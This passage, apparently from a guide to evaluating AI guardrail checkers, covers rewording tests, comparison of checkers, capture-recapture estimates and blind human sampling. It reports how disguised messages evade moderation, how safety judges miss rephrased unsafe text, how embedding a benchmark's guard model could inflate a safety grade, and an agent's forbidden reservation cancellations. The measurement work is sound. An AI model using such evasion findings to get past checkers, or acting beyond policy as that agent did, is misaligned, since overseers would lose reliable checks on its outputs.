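Rewording drafts that the checker passed, then checking them again, can uncover some of the violations it missed. In the running example, the checker passed 9,752 drafts, 50 of which were violations. Suppose that after rewording, it catches 10 of those 50 and also blocks 1% of the 9,702 compliant drafts, or about 97. People would then read the 107 drafts whose verdict changed and find 10 violations, about one in every 11. If they read passed drafts at random, they would find one in every 195. The other 40 violations would stay hidden because the checker misses them in both wordings. This test is therefore efficient for finding examples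 of missed violations, but it cannot show how many there are.

### Tests of moderation software

Moderation software for social media does a similar job to a guardrail's checker, and researchers have tested it this way in text, images and audio. For *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,000 real messages. Annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and found that 121 of those had been disguised to get past a filter. The researchers grouped the disguises into 11 kinds, affecting single characters, words or whole passages, and turned each kind into a same-verdict relation. A person could still recognise the altered text as toxic, so the software should still have flagged it.

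One study tested three commercial systems and two research models on altered versions of abusive, pornographic or spam messages that the system had flagged in their original form. Its "error finding rate" is the share of altered messages that the system failed to flag. This rate reached 83.9% for Google's system, 82.5% for Huawei's and about 50% for Baidu's.

Those headline figures come from the worst combination of relation and message type for each system. Every system passed all the tests for one of the 11 relations. On abusive messages, the failure rate for Google's system under the other ten ranged from 19.4% to 83.9%. Huawei's system never failed under three relations but failed more than 75% of the time under three others. The procedure reports each relation separately because an average would have hidden these differences, which the developers most needed to know about.

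The error finding rate also depends on the choice of source messages. Google's system flagged only 168 of 537 pornographic messages in their original form. The researchers dropped the 369 it missed, as their method required, so the rate leaves out more than two thirds of the messages. Anyone quoting such a rate should also give the number of source messages that the checker missed before any change.

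Two annotators checked 1,100 of the altered messages and gave them an average toxicity of 4.51 out of 5, which is good evidence that the alterations mostly preserved the meaning. But they checked a sample of the generated messages, not each breach, so the 83.9% is a raw figure like the 15% in the example above, not a confirmed one like the 12%. The alterations also imitate people trying to evade a filter, and a model's ordinary rephrasing would probably cause fewer failures.

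The same approach produced widely varying results for images and audio. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes OASIS, which turns toxic text into images using 21 relations derived from 5,000 real images. Across five commercial systems and a research model, its error finding rate reached 100%. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes MTAM, which was built from 2,000 audio clips and 14 relations. Its maximum error finding rates for five commercial systems ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. The two studies used different relations, languages and source material, so these figures do not show that audio moderation is more reliable than image moderation.

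Checkers built on language models can also react to wording when nobody is trying to fool them. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested models that judge whether a response is safe, using another language model to rewrite responses in different styles. It reports that one style increased a judge's miss rate for unsafe responses by as much as 24 percentage points, with almost no effect on human judgements. Another style slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, likewise found large swings in the safety scores that guard models give to paraphrases of the same text. This is probably because many checkers rely on the form of a text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found this reliance in all five moderation systems it tested, including two current multilingual guard models.

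Not every checker has this weakness, so an evaluator has to test the particular one in use. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight safety judges by varying how each reply was presented while keeping its content the same. Most of the judges barely changed their verdicts, but the worst language-model judge reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, though it disagreed with itself only 0.5% of the time on repeats of the same input.

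Tuzhykov's study provides evidence on the flip relation from 149 pairs of a harmful message and a near-copy without the harmful element. The service judged both messages correctly in 139 pairs (93.3%). It wrongly flagged 5.8% of near-copies, the highest rate for any type of harmless message, compared with 1.3% of other legitimate messages on the same topics. All the messages were synthetic and one person reviewed the labels, so the 93.3% may not carry over to real traffic.

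Tuzhykov also translated 238 English messages into Ukrainian to test whether the service's verdicts stayed the same. The service was right in only one language for 11 of them, four in English and seven in Ukrainian. Its decisions changed between identical runs often enough that about five such disagreements would be expected without any translation. The result is reassuring about the service's performance in Ukrainian, at least for translated text.

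### How many breaches are real

The largest study of false alarms covers general language tasks. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for language software and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. They used it to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related. Over 561,267 tests, the models breached the relations 18% of the time on average. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

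The researchers then read more than 900 of the breaches and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The rest were false alarms, mostly because the change to the input altered its meaning too much, or too little when the relation called for a different answer. A misspelling, for instance, could make a question unintelligible. *LLMORPH*, their later description of the tool (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

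The researchers read equal numbers of breaches from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of breach count as much in the 62% as common ones. Multiplying 18% by 62% therefore doesn't show that 11% of tests exposed real faults. An operator who wants a confirmed rate should review a random sample of breaches within each relation and work out the rate for that relation.

A guardrail should avoid one source of these false alarms because it has only two possible answers. When a model answers freely, the tester has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and LLMORPH's automatic comparison often got this wrong. For example, it failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply. The problem did not arise in the task with three fixed answers. For a guardrail, the main thing left to check is whether the changes to the draft are faulty.

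Repeating a test does not remove false alarms caused by a faulty change. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 tests that had failed and ran each nine more times. Of these false alarms, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense because a rewording that changes the meaning does so in every run. Repeated runs help an evaluator set aside unstable verdicts, but only someone who reads the pair of inputs can tell whether the relation being tested applied to it.

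### When the relation holds and the verdict is wrong

A checker that is wrong about both members of a pair still satisfies the same-verdict relation. Cho and colleagues could measure how often wrong answers go undetected in this way, because their source inputs came with correct answers. In about 27% of all tests, the model's answer to the source input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the model breached the relation, so the relations caught only about a quarter of the wrong source answers. In a further 11%, the source answer was right but the model breached the relation. A test with labels only for the source inputs would have missed these inconsistencies.

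The same mechanism applies to guardrails, but their tasks and error rates differ, so the 27% is not an estimate for them. For example, a checker that never sees tool arguments will pass an email address there however the evaluator rewords it. A blind spot that large would likely produce a perfect same-verdict score.

An operator should be careful about rewarding consistency. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases, which reduced the variation by about 58% while accuracy improved slightly. But they also found that training towards a standard target, such as the mean or median of the paraphrases' scores, can make a guard model less safe. If a model misses a violation in most wordings, training it towards the median score teaches it to miss the same violation in the other wordings too.

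Reviewers also can't tell from a breach alone which of the two verdicts is wrong. In an example from the LLMORPH tool, a model had to name features formed by glaciers using only the statement that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It first answered "unknown", then "cirque" when only the spacing of the text had changed. Cho and colleagues treat "unknown" as correct, because the statement doesn't mention anything that glaciers form. But glaciers do carve cirques, so a reviewer relying on general knowledge would have chosen "cirque". For the same reason, people who review a guardrail's breaches need to check them against the policy, and they should send unclear cases to the policy's owner instead of guessing.

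The relations can also contain the same mistake as the rules. For example, the purchasing rule in the previous section leaves out the policy's exception for contract renewals. If whoever wrote that rule also writes the relations, they might include one requiring the verdict to stay the same when a new contract is changed to a renewal. The checker would hold both purchases for approval, and the test would report no breach. Someone working only from the policy would write a flip relation for the same change, and the checker would fail it on every pair. As with planted violations, an outsider should therefore write the relations, or at least review them against the policy.

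Combining relations with reference labels deals with the shared errors more directly. If people label 100 drafts and the evaluator rewords each one five times, the labels also apply to the 500 new versions, provided someone has checked that they keep the original meaning. The evaluator can then compare each verdict with the label as well as with the other verdicts, so a violation that the checker misses in all six wordings counts as six errors instead of perfect consistency. As with reworded planted cases, the evaluator should treat the six versions of a draft as a group when calculating an interval around the miss rate.

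## Comparing the checker with other checkers

If a checker misses a violation in every wording, rewording the draft cannot expose it, but a different checker might catch it because it may miss different violations. In *differential testing*, an evaluator runs several checkers on the same outputs and asks people to examine the cases where the verdicts differ.

### From compilers to guardrails

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL used differential testing on C compilers, which translate source code into programs a machine can run. A generator wrote huge numbers of random C programs whose correct output nobody knew. The engineers gave each program to several compilers and compared the results. The system discarded the test if everything ran normally and the outputs matched. If DIGITAL's compiler crashed or got stuck, or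 if the outputs differed, the system filed the test by type of failure.

The system then cut each filed test from 500 or 600 lines to the few that still caused the problem. A person had to decide whether the test revealed a fault, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two different results can both be correct. The method found new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers that DIGITAL was using for comparison.

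The procedure needs few changes for a guardrail:

1. Save a set of drafts from before any blocking, with their prompts and tool calls, and give every checker the same set.
2. Give every checker the same policy if it accepts one. If it has a built-in definition of a violation, write down how that differs from the policy.
3. Record each verdict, and count errors and timeouts separately.
4. Sort the drafts by agreement pattern.
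5. Send the disagreements to people who judge them against the policy without seeing the verdicts. Add a random sample of the drafts on which the checkers agree.

The random sample is the main difference from McKeeman's method. DIGITAL could discard every test on which the compilers agreed, because it was looking for bugs and could always generate more tests. An evaluator who wants to know how many violations a checker misses also has to look at cases where the checkers agree.

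In the running example, checker A catches 150 of the 200 violations among 10,000 drafts and wrongly blocks 98 compliant drafts. Suppose checker B catches 140 violations, including 130 that A also catches. B also wrongly blocks 98 compliant drafts, including 20 that A also blocks.

| | Violations | Compliant drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both block | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Only A blocks | 20 | 78 | 98 |
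| Only B blocks | 10 | 78 | 88 |
| Neither blocks | 40 | 9,624 | 9,664 |

The evaluator starts with only the last column. By reading the 88 drafts that only B blocks, the evaluator finds 10 of the 50 violations A missed, or about one for every nine drafts read. Among all the drafts that A passes, only one in 195 is a violation, so B makes the search far more efficient. But the other 40 missed violations are in the bottom row, among the drafts that both checkers pass.

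### Programs that failed together

Agreement between checkers would be strong evidence if their errors were unrelated. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s, when some proposed running several separately written programs and accepting the majority's answer. Advocates also suggested testing two versions against each other and treating any output they agreed on as correct.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with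 those of another program they had checked extensively.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures were not confined to programs written by students from one university.

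About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. For the same reason, two people writing rules to detect email addresses could both overlook "mary at example dot com".

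Some advocates of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that the critics had described their work inaccurately. They had originally rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for only one fairly small problem, and did not claim that using several versions never helps.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can assume separately written programs fail independently, or establish it by experiment at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Guardrail checkers fail much more often than such software is allowed to, so an evaluator can measure how often they fail on the same drafts if people label enough of them.

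In one respect, a guardrail is harder to test by comparison than the students' programs. Each test of those programs produced 241 values, so two programs could fail the same test with different wrong results, and comparing them would still reveal a problem. A checker has only two possible verdicts, so two checkers that are both wrong about a draft always agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

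### Shared errors among language models

Separately developed language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from HELM, a public collection of tests, to compare 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%.

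Other researchers have measured this overlap in models used as judges. They often express it as an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges when r is 0 and to only one when r is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, so they were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a ten-judge panel was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

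These values depend on the judges and the task, so an evaluator should not apply them to a particular guardrail. Some apparent shared errors may instead be mistakes in the reference labels. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions. The paper suggests flawed questions and shared misconceptions as possible explanations. The sample was small, and the result of the test for shared wrong answers was not statistically significant. Even so, rechecking a label is sensible when every checker contradicts it.

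A majority vote does not remove shared errors. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. An evaluator will therefore usually learn more by having people read the disagreements than by treating the majority verdict as a reference label.

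### Estimating what both checkers missed

It is tempting to estimate the hidden violations from the overlap between two checkers. Ecologists do something similar with *capture-recapture*. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries a mark. For two checkers, the formula is:

estimated violations = (violations A catches × violations B catches) / violations both catch

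The estimate treats B's catches as a sample of all violations. If A caught 105 of the 140 violations that B caught, that suggests A has a recall of 75%. Since A caught 150 violations in total, there should be 150 / 0.75 = 200 violations overall. People must first confirm which blocked drafts really are violations, because wrongful blocks would distort all three counts.

The estimate is right only if the violations B catches are no easier for A to catch than other violations. The table holds A's catches at 150, B's at 140 and the true total at 200, and varies only the number of violations that both catch.

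| Violations both catch | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (independent errors) | 200 | 15 | 15 |
| 120 | 175 | 5 | 30 |
| 130 | 162 | 1 or 2 | 40 |

With an overlap of 130, A appears to have a recall of 130 / 140, or 93%, but its true recall is 75%. The evaluator has found 160 different violations and would estimate from the formula that only one or two remain. Recall is inflated here for the same reason as in the typhoid example, where two tests found the same easy infections.

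Overlaps of this size are plausible. The 120 row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between the two checkers' misses, close to the average for the nine judges. The 130 row corresponds to 0.63, slightly above the 0.60 of the most similar pair on that panel. The comparison is rough because the panel's figures cover all errors, not just missed violations.

If the same violations are easy for both checkers to catch, the estimate is too low, and an evaluator can report it as a probable minimum. The estimate can also be too high if each checker tends to catch what the other misses. An overlap of only 95, for example, would give an estimate of 221. The formula cannot show which applies. To find out, people have to label a random sample of the drafts that both checkers passed, which also gives a better estimate of the hidden violations.

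### Choosing a second checker

The best second checker fails for different reasons than the first, even if it is less accurate. It runs on saved drafts, so it doesn't need to be fast or cheap enough for live use. Sharing an author, model or set of rules can hide errors, and the measurements above show that changing only one of these may not help much.

Choosing a model from another company is easy but not enough to prevent shared errors. In the HELM results, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the errors of two leading models from rival developers may overlap a great deal. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors, though model family made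 a clear difference on one dataset.

Different developers may train their classifiers on the same public dataset, or on labels that the same language model produced, so an evaluator should ask where the labels came from as well as who trained the classifier. As with planted violations, whoever writes the second checker's rules or prompt should work only from the policy.

Changing the method, and the information the checker reads, can make a larger difference. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared several ways of scoring 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations at an airline and a retailer:

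- A language-model judge read the transcript and passed or failed the agent.
- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database, and the actions the agent had taken, with the correct ones.
- A short program checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change had occurred.

When the judge scored a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. All three methods passed the agent in 52.6% of conversations and failed it in 2.7%. Only the judge passed the agent in 20.1%, and only the benchmark's scoring failed it in 23.0%.

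Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, and so did a version of it that had been given the policy. An evaluator comparing only those two judges would have seen perfect agreement and missed the forbidden changes.

The short program flagged all 11 forbidden changes, but this test favored it. The study counts a case as a forbidden change only if the agent made a change the task did not call for, which is exactly what the program looks for. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which human labelers judged that the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The program caught 24 of these, and the basic judges caught between 6 and 9. Most of the program's misses were changes that the task called for but the agent made with the wrong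 details or at the wrong time.

Without the policy, a stronger judge model caught 34 of the 53 failures. With the policy it caught 51, but it also wrongly flagged 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. That many false alarms would make it unusable as a live guardrail, though it could still be worthwhile as a second checker on saved outputs if the evaluator has enough people to review what it flags.

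The labels are also limited because one of the two annotators was the study's author and the other worked at the same organisation. The program also needs somebody to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. That is much less work than specifying the correct final database, but it still adds to the work of using a checker that works differently.

### How far automatic judges differ

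Researchers have compared judges most often in studies of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model give answers its safeguards forbid. In these studies, the judge decides whether the model complied with the harmful request, much as an output checker does.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. On the 400 responses in JailbreakQR, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 81.2% for JailbreakBench to 92.5% for JADES. On the 330 in JailMeter-Eva, which leaves out plain refusals, JailbreakBench scored 69.6% and JADES 89.3%.

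JailbreakBench and JADES used the same underlying language model in this test, so the gap between them must come from their instructions and scoring procedures. JailbreakBench asks the model for one overall verdict, while JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. The same model can be a good or a mediocre checker depending on how the developer uses it, so an evaluator learns fairly little from knowing which model a checker uses.

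JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same researchers, so JADES's first place on JailbreakQR could reflect shared ideas about what counts as compliance. But JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which was released with a competing judge, so its lead is harder to dismiss, at least for English text of this kind.

The differences can be much larger when judges answer different questions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight jailbreak methods with three judges. For one method, tested on 150 combinations of request and model, the success rate depended almost entirely on the judge:

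| Judge | Counted as successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 of 150 | 62.7% |
| Language-model judge | 4 of 150 | 2.7% |

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. In 31 of 50 final responses, one of the tested models only repeated the request in English, without refusing or answering it. The language-model judge instead assessed whether the response was specific and convincing.

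The pattern did not hold for every method. For another method, the classifier counted no successes and the language-model judge counted 56 of 150, so the evaluator cannot rank the judges from lenient to strict. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent reference labels, so they do not say which judge was wrong. The judges also handled multiple responses differently. Keyword matching counted a success if any response passed, whereas the classifier scored a single response that a separate model had selected. Part of the gap may come from that selection, so a differential test should give every checker the same saved outputs.

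*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human labels for responses to jailbreak attempts, but only for responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which limits what the labels can show. People agreed that 1,437 of the flagged responses were harmful and considered 5,205 harmless.

These add up to 6,642, which matches the total in the abstract and the sum of 2,370 labels by the researchers and 4,272 from a labelling service. The figure of 6,442 elsewhere in the paper is probably a typo. The paper also swaps the percentages for the two groups, giving harmful responses as 78% of the sample when they make up 22%.

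About four in five of the labelled flags were false alarms, which is strong evidence against counting this judge's flags as successful jailbreaks. But nobody labelled the responses it passed, so there is no way to estimate from this study how many harmful ones it missed.

The choice of sample also affects the claim in the paper's title. Four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Every response in that subset had already triggered the first judge, so the harmless ones were unusually likely to look harmful. The result suggests that the judges are unreliable on difficult cases, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary traffic.

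The study does provide more direct evidence that safety judges share errors. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. A judge was also much less accurate than usual on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

### When the benchmark and the product share a guard model

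Shared errors can also affect a public safety grade. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include universities and technology companies. Version 1.0 sends 12,000 confidential prompts to a chatbot and grades it by the share of responses that break a written standard.

MLCommons uses several language models together to judge the responses, because a single model might favour its own developer's products. The candidates included public *guard models*, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, which developers also use as guardrail checkers. MLCommons fine-tuned some of its judges for the benchmark. It keeps the final selection and the rule for combining their verdicts secret, because a developer could otherwise put the same group of judges inside a product and get a perfect score without making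 the product perfectly safe.

Ghosh and colleagues report that mistakes by the judges were the largest source of error they observed. They designed the group of judges mainly to avoid passing harmful responses, so they accept many false alarms. They argue that this does limited damage to the grades, because a product is graded mostly relative to a reference system, which the same judges scored with the same bias.

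That argument is weaker if the product uses one of the benchmark's guard models. A benchmark judge identical to the product's own checker will normally pass everything the product releases, just as the checker would in a rescan. How much this matters depends on the benchmark's combining rule, which is secret.

Suppose a benchmark has three judges, each of which catches 75% of violations, with independent errors. If two of the three must flag a response, the group catches 84% of violations. If one judge has already screened the product's responses, the remaining violations are ones it missed, so both of the other judges must flag them, and the group catches only 56%. If a single flag is enough, the rate falls only from 98% to 94%.

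Under the two-flag rule, the relative grade changes as well. Suppose the reference system doesn't use the guard model, and the product actually produces 1.8 times as many violations as the reference. If we ignore false alarms, the benchmark would measure only 1.2 times as many, which would raise the product from "Fair" to "Good" on AILuminate's scale. The real effect could be smaller, since fine-tuning may have made the benchmark's version of a guard model behave differently from the public one.

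MLCommons lists a deliberate form of this problem as a possible failure, in which a developer puts the benchmark's evaluator inside a product. Its remedies include keeping the evaluator private and using a backup evaluator with human checks on sampled responses. Keeping the evaluator private makes deliberate copying harder, but it does not prevent accidental overlap when a developer chooses a popular guard model. It also stops customers from checking for that overlap.

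Human checks could reveal the effect if they include enough responses that the judges passed, with separate results for each product. MLCommons says one possible safeguard is to check its evaluator on a representative sample from every new system. The description of version 1.0 does not include those results, so the accidental case remains unresolved. MLCommons may not know which guard models a product uses, because a developer can add safeguards behind the interface MLCommons uses for testing. A customer can ask the developer to name them, then ask MLCommons whether any are among its judges. MLCommons could answer yes or no without revealing its other judges or how it combines their verdicts.

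## Having people judge a sample independently

Planted violations, reworded drafts and second checkers can all expose missed violations, but none of them reaches a violation that nobody thought to plant and that every checker passes in every wording. A random sample can include one, and a person who reads the sample against the policy can recognise it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the outputs the guardrail released and another from the drafts it blocked. Record the size of each group.
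2. Shuffle the two samples together and remove the checker's verdicts.
3. Give the raters the policy, not the checker's rules, along with the prompt, the tool calls and any records the policy depends on.
4. Have at least two people label every output without seeing each other's labels.
5. Send disagreements to a third person or a panel.
6. Keep the original labels alongside the final ones.

In the running example, an evaluator might draw 500 of the 9,752 released outputs and 100 of the 248 blocked drafts. The third step matters because raters working from the rule list would miss the 40 violations that no rule covers, just as the guardrail did.

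### Why the sample needs released outputs

Reviewing only the blocked drafts measures the checker's precision but not its recall. These drafts are convenient to start with because there are few of them, the log already lists them, and most contain something worth discussing. An operator who reads all 248 will learn that about 60% were real violations, so precision is about 60%, but will not see the 50 missed violations, which are all among the released outputs. The partial review in the SOC 2 study had the same limitation.

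Lawyers made the same mistake with search software in the 1980s. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports a test of an IBM system that held almost 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information and said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into searches. For each request, the lawyers read the results and asked for more searching until they stated in writing that they believed they had at least 75%.

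The researchers then drew random samples from the documents that the searches had not retrieved and gave them to the same lawyers, who did not know they were judging samples rather than their own search results. For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%.

The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they never saw the ones the search had missed. Blair and Maron blame the low recall on the difficulty of foreseeing the exact words that a useful document will contain. Someone who writes a pattern for email addresses and forgets "mary at example dot com" faces the same difficulty. Having a lawyer do the searching made little difference. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches, average recall was 15.2%, compared with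 10.7% for the paralegal, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Sampling the discarded documents is now common in legal *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. Lawyers call it an *elusion test*. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, defines it as a test on a sample from all the documents that nobody plans to hand over or read. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole discard pile. The test began with software that learns to classify documents, but a US judge applied its principles to an ordinary keyword search in 2018, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don’t Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018).

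ACEDS also warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the documents that people have already reviewed as well. The sample in the guardrail example includes 100 blocked drafts for this reason. An evaluator who finds the 50 missed violations but assumes that all 248 blocked drafts were violations will calculate a recall of 248 / 298, or 83%. The true figure is 75%, because 98 of the blocks were wrongful.

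A court order from an American price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), is a good model for the whole design. It requires a party that uses classification software to draw three random samples: 500 documents from those it found relevant, 500 from those its reviewers rejected, and 2,000 from those the software excluded before anyone read them. The party combines all 3,000 into one set, and a lawyer familiar with the case labels them without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had labelled it before.

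Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but not decisive. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or repeat what they already have. A guardrail evaluator can similarly ask raters to record which clause an output breaks and how serious the breach is, since one disclosed password may matter more than ten mildly rude replies.

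Gilbert's order has two weaknesses as a template. It requires only one expert, so nobody would notice that person's mistakes, and it allows the expert to have taken part in the original review.

### How many outputs to read

Missed violations are rare among released outputs, so small samples often contain none. If 0.51% of released outputs still contain violations, the chance that a sample of n outputs includes none is (1 − 0.0051)ⁿ, or about 8% for 500 outputs.

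| Released outputs read | Violations expected | Chance of finding none | Highest plausible rate if none turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 60% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 2.6 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 15.4 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

The last column is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is close to 3 / n when the count is zero. An operator who reads 500 outputs and finds no violations can say the remaining rate is probably below about 0.6%. This would support a promise to stay below 1%, but a claim of 0.1% would need about 3,000 outputs without a violation.

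Evaluators can find more violations with the same amount of reading by *oversampling*, or drawing more heavily from groups where violations are likely. In the previous section, a second checker blocked 88 of the outputs that the first had passed, and 10 of those were violations. The other 40 missed violations were among the remaining 9,664 outputs. If the evaluator reads all 88 and a random 412 of the rest, those 500 outputs will contain about 12 violations on average, compared with two or three in a simple random sample of 500.

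If a sample of 500 released outputs contains all 88 suspicious ones and 412 drawn at random from the other 9,664, raters might find 10 violations in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw share, 12 / 500 or 2.4%, would badly overstate the remaining violation rate because suspicious outputs are overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each output by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each of the 88 was certain to be chosen, so it counts once. Each of the 412 counts as 9,664 / 412, or about 23.5, outputs. The estimated total is 10 + 2 × 23.5 = 57 violations, or 0.58% of released outputs.

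In this example, oversampling is better for collecting violations than for measuring how many there are. Most of the missed violations are in the larger group, and there is about an 18% chance that the 412 contain none of them. The estimate would then be 10, when the true number is 50. Oversampling improves the estimate much more when the risky group contains most of the violations, which may be true of outputs that mention customer records.

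Every output also needs some chance of being selected. Blair and Maron sampled only from parts of the database they expected to be rich in relevant documents, because for most requests less than 2% of the database was relevant. Documents outside those parts had no chance of being chosen, so the researchers could not extrapolate to the full database. Their 20% is therefore a maximum for the true recall.

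### Hiding the verdict

People who see an automatic label before choosing their own tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in an experiment with 410 paid annotators. In the main task, annotators marked which themes from a fixed list appeared in 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

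Annotators who saw the language model's suggestions accepted them often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers graded the model against these assisted labels, its measured performance also rose significantly. Self-scoring inflates a success rate in the same way, except that here the model's verdicts reach the score through people. An evaluator who reports that "humans reviewed every label" may have used assisted labels like these.

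The effect of the suggestions is hard to spot. Annotators who saw them in the New York task reported more confidence in their answers and failed simple comprehension questions about as often as everyone else, so an ordinary attention check would not have revealed the influence. The suggestions also did not save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those with suggestions took between 66 and 91, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

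The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective, the unaided annotators often disagreed, and Schroeder and colleagues compared the assisted labels with a majority vote rather than a known truth. A clear-cut violation, such as a customer's address printed in full, would probably leave less room for influence. But checkers make many of their mistakes on borderline drafts, and evaluators most need independent labels there. Discussing other experiments, Dietz and colleagues report that people conform to a model's judgement even when it is demonstrably wrong, and that reviewers begin to agree passively as they tire.

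Raters can sometimes infer the guardrail's verdict even after the "verdict" column is removed from the spreadsheet. If the released outputs and blocked drafts are in separate files, raters can tell them apart by the file names. They can also recognize a stock refusal, or the tag {EMAIL} where a filter has masked an address. To test the checker, the evaluator should show raters the draft as the model wrote it. If the evaluator also wants to know whether the edited version was safe to release, raters can label that version separately.

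Shuffling the groups probably also helps raters stay attentive. A rater who reads only released outputs will see about one violation in every 195 and may start to skim. In the mixed sample of 600, about one output in ten is a violation.

Some workflows have to show reviewers the verdict, for example when a moderator decides whether to uphold a block. Dietz and colleagues suggest planting deliberately wrong verdicts there and rewarding reviewers who catch them. The share of wrong verdicts that reviewers accept directly measures how far they defer to the checker. Dietz and colleagues also recommend comparing reviewed labels with labels that people produced on their own.

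### Why one rater is not enough

When violations are rare, even a careful rater can distort the measured violation rate. Suppose one person reads the 500 released outputs, catches nine in ten violations and wrongly flags one in 100 compliant outputs. The sample contains two or three violations, but this person will report about seven, five of them mistakes. The remaining violation rate will look nearly three times as high as it is, even though the rater judges about 99% of the outputs correctly.

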